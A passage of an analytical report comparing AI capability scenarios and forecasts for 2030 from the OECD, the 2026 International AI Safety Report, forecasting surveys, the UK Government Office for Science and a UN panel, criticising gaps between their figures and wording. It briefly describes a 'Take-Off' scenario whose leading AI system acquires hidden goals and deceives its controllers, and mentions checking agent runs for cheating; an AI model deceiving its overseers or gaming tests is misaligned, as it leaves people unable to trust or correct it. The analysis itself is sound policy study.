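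Hobbs and colleagues partly address this with eight variants, two for each scenario. In "Simple Robots", a variant of slowing progress, physical abilities catch up a little. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but memory doesn't improve, which also holds back social interaction and problem solving. "Digital-Only AI" has strong reasoning but only the physical skills of 2024. In the two variants of accelerating progress, AI either equals people at everything or surpasses them.

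All but the last of these variants change each affected score by only one level. None of the variants describes a system that outperforms every mathematician but has the common sense of a 2024 model. Using one average score for each of the nine abilities also hides differences within them. For example, the OECD gives a single score for knowledge, learning and memory, although systems are excellent at retrieving facts and poor at learning from experience.

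A set of scores doesn't have to describe one system. The creativity rating of 3 came from systems such as Google's AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in chess, while typical language models were at level 2. A set of 4s could equally describe a single machine that can do everything fairly well or several specialised machines that nobody has managed to combine, but a government might assume the first.

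The OECD suggests comparing the abilities a job requires with the abilities AI has. Suppose, as an invented example, that a care worker's job needs language at level 4, social interaction at level 3 and physical manipulation at level 3. If progress slows, AI meets the first two requirements but falls short on manipulation, so the job is fairly safe from automation. If progress continues, AI meets all three. But AI also meets all three in "Simple Robots", where overall progress is slow. For a minister planning care work, whether robots improve therefore matters more than the overall speed of AI progress.

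GO-Science takes a different approach, with three speeds of technical progress and other uncertainties that separate its five scenarios within them.

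## The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which sets scenarios beside forecasts

The OECD's four scenarios came out in two documents on 3 February 2026. One was the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, which includes a shortened version in a section called "Capabilities by 2030". Bengio writes in his foreword that the team wanted "more specific scenarios and forecasts" than the first edition had. They therefore added predictions from studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects expert forecasts and checks their accuracy. The report gives no probabilities for the four scenarios, but within a few pages of them it includes several numbers that look like probabilities.

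### From inputs to abilities

Bengio and colleagues start from compute, algorithms and data, the three inputs to AI progress. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, alongside the fivefold growth in compute and the gains in algorithms already described. They consider separately whether this growth can last until 2030 and what it would produce if it did.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that growth in training compute can last until around 2030, but their figures for that growth don't agree. The box of key findings gives a possible 125-fold increase by 2030. A page later, the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues, which is about 25 times larger. Fivefold annual growth produces the first figure in three years and the second in five. The smaller figure may allow for constraints, but the report doesn't explain the gap.

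Their figure for algorithms has a similar problem. They write that at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less compute. The upper bound is sixfold a year, which compounds to nearly 1,300 over four years. The 10 to 100 range fits their middle estimate of threefold a year, which compounds to 81. Officials who write rules around a fixed amount of training compute need to know which rate is right, because it determines how soon a model below the limit could match today's best.

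The effects of the extra inputs are even less certain. Scaling laws predict technical scores, which can rise without making a product worth its price. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the laws predicted. GPT-5 did better on a range of tests and probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Some abilities also appear suddenly. Language models were poor at adding large numbers until researchers prompted them to work step by step, and then their accuracy jumped.

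Gains from reasoning training may not carry over to fields such as law, and success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. Models that completed half of the software tasks lasting two and a half hours completed fewer than a quarter of those lasting four hours. Progress could therefore slow, continue or accelerate even if every input grows on schedule. Most of the range in the four scenarios comes from this uncertainty about how much the inputs will improve capabilities.

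### Which bottlenecks could bind before 2030

Bengio and colleagues now expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, up from 1 to 5 gigawatts in the first edition a year earlier. They judge that American power projects can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, and conclude that energy will probably not stop compute from growing this decade. Ten gigawatts is the midpoint of their range, and a 16-gigawatt run would need more power than they think is likely to be available.

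The 2026 report gives a similarly confident assessment of chip supply. A company can keep its compute growing by taking a larger share of the world's supply, and one study estimates that a single developer may own 10% to 40% of the AI chips in data centres. The report repeats the first edition's estimate that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. But if training runs grew fivefold a year, the rate used elsewhere in the report, they would be about 78,000 times larger in 2030 than in 2023, which would leave almost no margin in chip supply.

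Developers who run short of text can turn to video, which might add 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as the good text on the public internet. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and extracting the useful content will take new techniques. Training on model-generated data is risky in subjects where answers are hard to check, because errors compound when each generation of models learns from the last.

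Bengio and colleagues offer reassurance about every one of these inputs except money. Meta planned to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure and OpenAI $500 billion, while many businesses were struggling to put AI to use and consumers' trust in it was low on average. If AI developers cut their spending, further gains would depend mostly on better algorithms. The report's conclusion about chips depends on sustained investment, and it calls doubt about that investment "a major reason" for uncertainty about AI's abilities. It doesn't rank the bottlenecks, but its evidence suggests that a shortage of money is the most likely to limit progress before 2030.

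The report also counts slow adoption as a bottleneck. Medical AI systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. Delays like this probably slow progress mainly by postponing the income that would pay for the next model.

Automated AI research could instead speed up progress. Bengio and colleagues write that if each advance in AI also speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years. But they note that AI research is slow, because researchers work towards ambiguous goals and take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has made a model better.

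### The forecasts and who made them

Most of the report's forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which gives the first results of a monthly FRI survey. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. One question asked how AI systems would score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the models have not seen. Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best score they cited at the time was about 25%.

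The "50% chance" refers to the score that each expert thought AI had an even chance of beating. The median answer for 2030 was 75%, and Bengio and colleagues report only that figure. In the study, 23% of experts named a score of at least 90%, which Murphy and colleagues count as having essentially solved the test, and the median answer from the public was 50%. Bengio and colleagues also call the problems "undergraduate-level", although their own technical supplement describes about half as graduate-level and a quarter as research questions.

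The panel's median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030, up from a current share that Murphy and colleagues put at about 1%. Bengio and colleagues leave out the number for self-driving cars, writing that experts expect deployment to be "still limited" in 2030. The median expert in the study expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by then, up from well under 1% at the end of 2024. Deployment would be limited in that four in five trips would still have a driver, but the increase would be enormous, and readers might have preferred to see the figure.

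The printed forecasts don't show how much experts disagreed. Murphy and colleagues asked for more than a single value on many questions, and found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, with each expert's own uncertainty making up the rest. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 9%. Bengio and colleagues could have included a range like that by adding one clause to each forecast.

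The forecast most relevant to the fastest scenario comes from a different and much smaller pilot study. METR (2025) and FRI asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely it was that six years of AI progress would happen within any two-year period before 2029. The median answers were 20% and 8%, respectively. The question defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms and measures how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model.

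Bengio and colleagues add that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That was true only of the superforecasters. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%, so a reader who assumes that 18% applies to both groups would wrongly conclude that the experts had become more sceptical. The wording also obscures the most useful result. METR found that seeing AI compete with people on projects of this length would resolve most of the disagreement between the two groups, which makes this a useful development for governments to watch for.

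METR calls the results suggestive and warns that some of its aggregate figures are fragile. Bengio and colleagues call the study a pilot but don't mention that it had 18 participants and the larger survey had 339.

### Forecasts that don't weigh the scenarios

Bengio and colleagues place the forecasts in the discussion of inputs, bottlenecks and abilities, and the scenarios in a separate box. The only link between the two is a sentence introducing the scenarios as an analysis that considers "current trends and uncertainties, including those detailed above". They do not explain whether a FrontierMath score of 75% would suggest slowing or continuing progress.

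The forecasts are hard to use for choosing between the scenarios, because the scenarios don't mention FrontierMath or give a share of electricity. A forecast can help readers choose only if the scenarios imply different values for the quantity being forecast. Readers can still draw some loose inferences. If AI takes 7.4% of American electricity in 2030, investment probably hasn't collapsed, which removes one cause of a stall. But companies could also use that much power to run models that had stopped improving.

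FRI asked experts a question much closer to the scenarios. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the experts gave average weights of 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Bengio and colleagues used other figures from the same survey but left out these weights, although the paper appeared on 10 November 2025 and they accepted evidence published before December.

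The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, not how likely each future was. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it slow, should have answered 25% for slow. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless present the averages as the chances that experts gave each future. In the discussion under a critical post by titotal, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one commenter also argued that even the slowest option assumed so much progress that the answers were difficult to interpret.

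The FRI and OECD futures don't match well either. In FRI's rapid future, robots in advanced factories do the full range of the most dexterous work, while robots in the OECD's accelerating scenario still mostly lag behind people. FRI's slow future includes AI that can handle about half of all eight-hour freelance coding jobs, which puts it between the OECD's stalled and slowing scenarios. Assigning FRI's weights of 28%, 49% and 23% to the OECD's scenarios would therefore have been a mistake. Bengio and colleagues could still have printed the weights with these warnings. They already publish the results of an 18-person pilot, and readers would have learned that a large panel considered neither extreme a remote possibility.

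### A likelihood judgement in the wording

The report assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, but the surrounding text leans towards continued improvement. Bengio and colleagues write in the introduction that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", without citing a survey. In the executive summary, they call the trajectory uncertain but find current trends "consistent with continued improvement". They open the capabilities chapter by projecting that continued investment will drive further progress through 2030. Yet in the key findings of "Capabilities by 2030", they report little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely.

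These statements are compatible because AI improves in three of the four scenarios, and most experts could expect improvement while disagreeing about its speed. The wording therefore counts against a stall but does not rank the other three scenarios.

In the OECD's third scenario, "Progress continues", AI keeps its recent rapid pace. Someone who has read in the introduction that AI "will continue to improve" could reasonably take this scenario to be the one that most experts expect. The box of key findings strengthens that impression, since its only estimate of what AI will be able to do in 2030 assumes the current rate of progress. Bengio and colleagues also write that events since the first edition have "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" described there. Neither edition defines rapid progress, but this is the closest they come to saying which of the first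 edition's three speeds AI had followed.

An attentive reader will thus probably conclude that progress is most likely to continue at roughly its recent pace, with a slowdown as the main alternative and a stall as the least likely outcome. The evidence on inputs supports this conclusion fairly well. But Bengio and colleagues never state it as their judgement, so nobody can ask them how confident they are in it or hold them to it in 2030.

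### What disappears in the summary and the retellings

The executive summary covers the whole subject in one paragraph, which leaves out FRI's forecasts and the disagreement over which path is most likely. It includes all four paths, but puts slowing and stalling in one clause and gives bottlenecks "in data or energy" as an example of a cause. Energy is an odd example, because the technical supplement concludes that it will probably not hold back compute before the end of the decade. Investment is more of a concern, but the summary mentions it only as a sign that developers are betting on further gains. A minister who read only the summary would worry about energy supply, when AI companies' revenue matters more.

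Three summaries shorten the message further: an Australian government page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a client briefing by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, and CADE's short news article *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

| Version | Paths to 2030 | Causes given | FRI's forecast figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capabilities by 2030" | Stall, slow, continue, accelerate | Several for each | Mathematics, electricity, faster AI research |
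| Executive summary | All four, with stall and slow combined | Data or energy; AI speeding up AI research | None |
| Australian government | All four, with stall and slow combined | None | None |
| Trowers & Hamlins | All four, each with a description | None | None |
| CADE | Slow, plateau, accelerate | None | None |

The Australian page reproduces the executive summary's list almost word for word but omits the remark that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. The resulting unweighted list is closer to the OECD's intention than the summary is. The page then adds that the uncertainty "highlights a further need" for risk management. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, as the page notes, so this conclusion is the Australian government's, though a quick reader would attribute it to the scientists.

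Trowers & Hamlins keep the most detail on the scenarios. They tell clients that the publication contains forecasts from FRI but give none of them. They include one figure without its conditions, writing that the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months. Bengio and colleagues took the figure from Kwa and colleagues (2025), who measured the length of well-specified software tasks at an 80% success rate, and warned that such tasks leave out much of the messiness of real work. A client in retail or construction could easily think the doubling applied to her own business.

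CADE's account, in which progress "could slow, plateau, or accelerate", omits the possibility that it continues at the same pace. The omission is probably an accident of compression, but the full section gives that scenario the most support. The short description of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website doesn't mention 2030.

The forecasts appear only in the full section, and the shorter versions drop the causes of the four scenarios before they drop the scenarios themselves. Without the causes, the scenarios are of little use to an official because she can't tell what to monitor. If she reads that progress might slow, for example, she also needs to know that falling investment would be an early sign.

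### The case for mixing scenarios and forecasts, and the case against

Forecasts and scenarios are useful for different decisions. An electricity planner choosing a capacity can start from the median forecast of 7.4% of national consumption. A regulator deciding how to supervise AI systems that work without human help has little use for a percentage, but can use the scenarios' descriptions of what such systems might be like.

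*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for combining scenarios with forecasts. Language models largely drafted the study, which was produced for the American research organisation RAND under the direction of its staff. It concerns AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It recommends that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also note that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether her own actions would change that probability. Forecasts are more useful when they estimate how the outlook would change under a given condition, such as a fall in investment.

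The METR pilot did include such a question, and its result could have served as a signpost between the OECD's scenarios. Both groups of forecasters would put the chance of a threefold acceleration at about one in five if AI began to outperform people on month-long research projects. An official who saw this happen could give the accelerating scenario more attention. Officials could not get this kind of advice from scenarios or forecasts alone.

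The objection is that the report gives probabilities for side questions but not for the main one, and readers will use whichever number seems closest. Suppose an official wants to know the chance of the OECD's accelerating scenario. The closest figures she can find are 8% and 20%, so she writes in her briefing that experts put the chance between 8% and 20%. But those figures are for a burst of effective compute before 2029, which could happen without producing AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. AI could also reach that level by 2030 through steadier progress. If the report had given no probabilities, she would have known that she had no estimate for the scenario.

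Printed forecasts can also be wrong or go out of date. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it found in 2025 that domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY). The panel's 75% may likewise be too low. Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test, released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A score on the corrected version may not be comparable with the one the experts had in mind, yet the 75% will stay in print until the next edition.

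Sarma and colleagues' argument holds up against this objection, but it supports combining scenarios and forecasts more closely than Bengio and colleagues did. The four scenarios already differ in the length of software task that AI can complete in mid-2030, from 4 hours if progress stalls to more than a month if it accelerates. FRI could have asked its panel to forecast that length. The median and spread would have shown which scenarios the experts thought most likely and how much they disagreed.

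## The UK Government Office for Science's AI scenarios for 2030

The OECD's four scenarios differ mainly in how quickly AI improves. The British government's scenarios also differ in who controls AI, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. AI is equally capable in two of them, but one has an economic boom and the other has recession-level unemployment.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published two sets of AI scenarios. Officials and outside experts wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but GO-Science published it only in April 2025. The writers warned that they had worked quickly and might have missed some evidence, and they expected parts of the document to become outdated soon. GO-Science published the second set on 15 June 2026, with advice from outsiders including Shane Legg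 of Google DeepMind.

### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The method starts from critical uncertainties, which are factors that are important to the future and hard to predict. In 2023 the team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, access (including ownership and shortages of inputs), safety, use, and global cooperation. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed.

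For each factor, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI only responds to requests, under human supervision. At the high end, it is an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It can also set its own goals and improve itself. Access ranges from control by a few large technology companies to a market full of start-ups and open source developers, who let anyone download and adapt their models.

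Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To shorten the list, the team used morphological analysis, checking all 40 pairs of outcomes from different factors for pairs that made little sense together. Each pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary, so rejecting a few pairs can remove most of the list. Thirteen combinations remained, and rejecting four suitably chosen pairs would be enough to produce that number. The methodology chapter doesn't list the rejected pairs, so outsiders can't check these judgements.

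Experts then voted for five of the 13, choosing a set that was "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Some of the five differ from the combinations the experts thought most coherent. They expected high capability to go with controlled access, since the largest companies would probably have produced it, and low capability to go with open access, since smaller developers could catch up. Yet "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combines the highest capability with the most open access, and "AI Disappoints" combines the lowest capability with the most controlled access. Such combinations are useful for testing policies, but the experts did not select for likelihood, so the five are not necessarily the most likely futures.

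The Government Office for Science called the two-way split "unrealistically binary" and used it only to narrow the choice of scenarios. It then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor. The capability scores were 5 for "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", 4 for "AI Disrupts the Workforce", 3 for "AI 'Wild West'" and 1 for "AI Disappoints".

### The 2026 set

The second set has six critical uncertainties. GO-Science made job losses a separate uncertainty because how widely firms use AI and whether it replaces their workers are different questions. It also moved shortages of chips and data from access to capability, which they affect more directly. The uncertainty called "safety" became "security", and "use" became "adoption".

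Six factors with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations. GO-Science says it used the same method as before, but it reports no new shortlist or vote. Four of the five scenarios are rewritten versions of old ones, and GO-Science added the fifth, "Augmented Growth", to balance the risks with more opportunities. The 2026 set therefore looks like a revision of the old five, and outsiders cannot tell whether a fresh search through the 64 combinations would have produced the same scenarios.

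The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. The scores below come from the scenario narratives. A high access score means that many developers compete and leading systems are cheap and widely available, and a high security score means that AI is safer.

| Scenario | Progress by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
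| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If progress slows, AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. In software engineering, cyber security and other fields where a computer can check the answer, it outperforms experts and completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. On other well-defined tasks it is about as good as a competent human assistant. It is weak at original ideas, open-ended work and keeping skills it has learned since release, and people still have to step in occasionally. Robots do repetitive jobs in factories.

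If progress continues, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. People set the direction and AI works independently within it, making few enough errors that people trust it. AI also does much of the work of AI research, but shortages of computing power and good data reduce the gains.

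In the scenario where progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It learns continuously, can pursue a goal for any length of time and hardly ever makes mistakes. Automated research has started a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, and decades of scientific advances happen within years.

Scenarios within the same trajectory can differ a lot because of the other factors. In Slow Burn, an AI market correction in 2028 hurts investment, and organisations use AI widely but restrict what it may do on its own. In Open Frontier, AI is just as capable, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best. Businesses and criminals can both adapt these models cheaply, and criminals use AI to run cyberattack campaigns that last for weeks.

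The two scenarios in which progress continues differ more from each other. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff with AI, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad. A finance ministry would need more than a forecast of AI's abilities to know which of these outcomes to expect.

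The 2026 set leaves gaps at the top of the capability scale. In 2023 two scenarios scored 5 for capability, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with a 4. In 2026 only Take-Off scores 5, and its leading system acquired hidden goals in training and deceives the people meant to control it. So officials can no longer use the scenarios to test a policy against AI that outperforms experts and remains under control. The 2023 set also included highly capable AI that few people used. GO-Science acknowledges that such AI could still go largely unused, for example if law or organisational habits keep firms from adopting it, but none of the new scenarios shows this.

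### How the floor and the ceiling rose

Annex A of the 2026 report describes the three capability trajectories, and Annex C matches each new scenario to its closest predecessor, so readers can compare the editions. Both ends of the range are higher in the 2026 edition.

In the earlier set, the scenario with the least AI progress was AI Disappoints. In it, AI in 2030 makes factual errors, struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks, and usually needs close supervision. Only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use semi-autonomous agents, and investors have moved on to fusion energy and quantum computing. In Slow Burn, which replaced it as the lowest scenario, AI outperforms experts in several fields.

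Before the second edition came out, leading systems had already passed the capability level of AI Disappoints, the lowest scenario in the first edition. GO-Science writes that AI in 2026 already operates with high autonomy and surpasses experts in certain domains. The "AI bust" that AI Disappoints placed in 2025, with rapid disinvestment and a brief financial crisis, had not happened either. GO-Science reports that external funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% that year.

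The scores don't reflect this movement. "AI 'Wild West'" scored 3 for capability, and its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 because GO-Science wanted it to represent a slowdown. Yet the AI became far more capable between the two, going from convincing fake videos and cloned voices to software written almost entirely by machines. The workforce scenario's score fell from 4 to 3, which Annex C doesn't mention, even though its AI went from narrow and specialised to general enough to do most of a remote worker's job. The scores are comparable only within an edition, because 1 and 5 mark the limits of what GO-Science considered plausible at the time.

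In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", the scenario at the top of the 2023 range, a large company launches a system it calls AGI. The system can work on the same task for days or weeks and may be able to improve itself rapidly, though safety mechanisms have so far prevented that. In "Take-Off", one of five main scenarios published less than three years later, rapid self-improvement is already under way. The Government Office for Science had earlier treated runaway self-improvement as a "wildcard", an outcome it called "possible, but not likely" by 2030. That wildcard ended in AI that exceeds all humans at all tasks, which is slightly more than "Take-Off" describes.

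### A higher floor than the OECD's

GO-Science defines a capability score of 1 as systems "substantially more capable than those available today", so progress doesn't stop in any of the scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, which leaves at least two more years of rapid progress in every scenario. The first dated event that could show the set of scenarios to be wrong therefore also comes after 2028.

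GO-Science's evidence for growth until 2028 includes an estimate that the leading clusters of AI chips will be up to 20 times as powerful as today's. GO-Science says this is in line with a trend of doubling every ten months. But that trend gives an eightfold increase between mid-2026 and the end of 2028, so the estimate is weaker evidence for two more fast years than it appears.

GO-Science's range roughly matches the top three of the OECD's four scenarios. Its lowest trajectory is closest to the OECD's second scenario, in which progress slows. In both, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people days, is poor at learning after release and controls robots mostly in places such as factories or laboratories. The middle and top trajectories resemble the OECD's third and fourth scenarios, which also include month-long projects and regular automatic retraining. None of the trajectories is as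 low as the OECD's stalled scenario, in which systems in 2030 are much like those of 2025.

| | OECD, February 2026 | GO-Science, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | Systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025 | No scenario |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks of hours or days | Days-long tasks in fields where answers are checkable |
| Progress continues | Many digital tasks of about a month | Tasks of a month or longer |
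| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive abilities | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

GO-Science had some reason to drop the bottom of the range. METR's measurements had already exceeded the 4 hours that the OECD gave for stalled progress, and even Hobbs and colleagues thought some improvement likely. GO-Science adds that companies could gain a lot by building existing models into better products. That is a good argument that AI will become more useful, but it doesn't show that the models themselves will improve.

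According to the evidence chapter, the transformer design may have fundamental limits, and shortages of data or computing power could slow progress. These are also reasons to include a scenario in which progress stalls. Four years without any improvement is improbable, but scenarios are meant to cover improbable futures. The OECD kept its stall scenario because the evidence was insufficient to discount it, and GO-Science doesn't explain why it reached a different view.

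The omission matters most for plans that rely on AI getting better. For example, a tax office might plan to hire fewer staff because it expects AI to handle complicated appeals without supervision by 2030. Slow Burn tests this plan to some extent, since AI in that scenario needs occasional help and organisations limit its independence. But none of the UK scenarios would require the office to consider what it would do if AI in 2030 were as unreliable as it is now, as the OECD's stalled scenario would.

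### No likelihoods, but some predictions

GO-Science declares estimates of likelihood "outside the scope" of its report because of the deep uncertainty described earlier, and it states several times that the scenarios are "not predictions". The first edition came closest to giving a criterion for including a scenario, which was that the experts consulted "generally felt" it could happen, given the uncertainty. Some experts thought the outcomes in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" were implausible by 2030, but others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for, and GO-Science kept it.

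Two of the five scenarios have slowed progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, but these counts don't imply probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. GO-Science needed two scenarios to show how the same AI could have different consequences, and adding a third scenario with continued progress would not have made continued progress more likely.

GO-Science's first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". It describes its findings as patterns that recur across most or all of the scenarios, not as predictions. This pattern appears in every scenario because GO-Science assumed before writing them that AI would improve, and even the lowest capability score is above today's level. The scenarios therefore can't serve as evidence that AI will improve.

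The assumption is reasonable, and the first edition presented it more clearly. Before turning to the critical uncertainties, it listed drivers of change "with more certainty", which were present to some extent in the background of all five scenarios. One was that leading models would become more capable over the next few years. The evidence was that larger models had generally been better and that industry experts expected the next ones to use about ten times as much computing power. Readers could tell the forecasts from the open questions. The second edition presents a similar forecast as a finding.

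The key findings also imply that Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is less likely than the other scenarios, at least in that respect. GO-Science expects the market for leading AI models to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, and says the dominance of a few companies is "likely to continue or increase further". It also judges likelihood in Annex C, where it explains that it changed AI Disappoints to Slow Burn because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

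The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes in her foreword that the scenarios are not predictions and, in the next sentence, that it is clear AI "will have a profound impact by 2030". *AI and 2030*, a guide in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, reported that AI "could" have such an impact, which suits a set of unweighted scenarios better than McLean's wording.

People who use the scenarios still have to weigh them. The health department, for example, adapted only the three with more advanced AI. British officials have also since said which way they think AI is heading. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter on 30 November 2026 from the AI Security Institute, which had helped GO-Science make the 2026 set. The letter said that self-improvement without human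 involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

Self-improvement drives the Take-Off scenario. The institute gave no probability or date in the passages the newspaper quotes, and it said it was highly uncertain. But an official who had given all five scenarios equal attention since June now had a reason from within government to spend more time on Take-Off. The published scenarios do not give Take-Off this extra emphasis, and GO-Science has no system of weights that it could adjust.

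### Futures without new British policy

Neither set of scenarios includes any new action by the British government, an approach the Government Office for Science called "policy off". If a scenario already contained a British law on AI safety, an official using it to test such a law would count the law's effects twice.

The scenarios leave out new British policy, so each one is conditional. Slow Burn, for example, describes what might happen if AI progress slows and Britain does nothing new until 2030. The first edition called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing, so none of the scenarios could come true exactly as written, and their bad outcomes result partly from this omission. In 2023 the team also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. The five troubling scenarios therefore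 reflect the team's choice and are not evidence that AI will probably turn out badly.

GO-Science relaxed the second rule in 2026 by adding Augmented Growth, a scenario with an economic boom and good security. The scenario also seems to break the first rule. In it, allies including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom) have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems, so the UK government must have helped to agree them. Public services have also changed greatly, which is hard to imagine without government decisions. Officials would struggle to use Augmented Growth to test a proposal for international standards, because the scenario assumes that countries have already agreed on them.

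The scenarios include other governments' policies. In Take-Off, American officials control access to the leading systems, and in Open Frontier, export controls limit the supply of computing power. This makes sense for British ministers, who have to respond to these decisions but can't make them. American policymakers can't use the scenarios in the same way, because the scenarios already include some of the choices they would want to test.

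The rule affects some parts of the scenarios much more than others. Unemployment in Transformation Economy depends heavily on taxes, training and labour law, so estimating its probability would require an assumption about British policy. The speed of AI progress depends mainly on companies in the United States and China, and the first edition warned against overstating the influence of any single government. GO-Science could therefore have asked its experts how likely each of the three capability trajectories was, regardless of British policy, and still left the five scenarios without probabilities.

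## Official projections that hold only if current trends continue

In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI told governments that, if the recent rate of improvement continues, AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers ...". The panel took that rate from one study, which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The rest of the panel's Preliminary Report is much vaguer about what AI will be able to do.

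GO-Science had published its scenarios two weeks earlier, noting that they do not extrapolate from any single benchmark. A flaw in one test therefore can't discredit them, but they also include no growth rate that later measurements could contradict. The panel's projection is based on one test, so its usefulness depends on how that test works and how far ahead a reader extends the projection.

### Which rate has to continue

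The panel's summary doesn't name the study behind its doubling time of "four to seven months", but a later chart shows METR's time horizons doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. The range is therefore roughly a new rate and an old one, not a margin of error around a single estimate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration since 2024. The panel doesn't explain which of the two rates it means by "if this rate of improvement continues".

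The panel also leaves out the success rate. METR's figures are for a 50% success rate, so an agent that "will soon complete" a week's work would fail at about half of such tasks.

The chapter on the science and future of AI has more caveats, but the panel doesn't connect them to the doubling time. It writes that progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", and two pages later that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, had concluded five months earlier that energy would probably not stop compute from growing this decade. The two findings are compatible, since a shortage can slow growth without stopping it, but the panel doesn't estimate how much the shortage affects whether the doubling will last.

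The same chapter lists "possible future artificial intelligence trajectories" for the short, medium and long term. These are stages of one path, from early agents, through systems that understand cause and effect, to agents that improve themselves. The panel gives no dates or likelihoods for them and does not describe a future in which progress stalls.

Panel members had to agree only broadly, and the panel states that no member has to endorse every point. According to the United Nations (2026), a first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. UN News' *‘The science is here’* repeats the panel's warning that AI agents "will soon complete" tasks that take days or weeks, but omits the condition that the rate of improvement continues.

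### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, whose results a computer can check. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If three people take one, one and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3.3 hours, but the geometric mean is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who checked the task.

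An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR searches the runs for cheating, both with software and by hand, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

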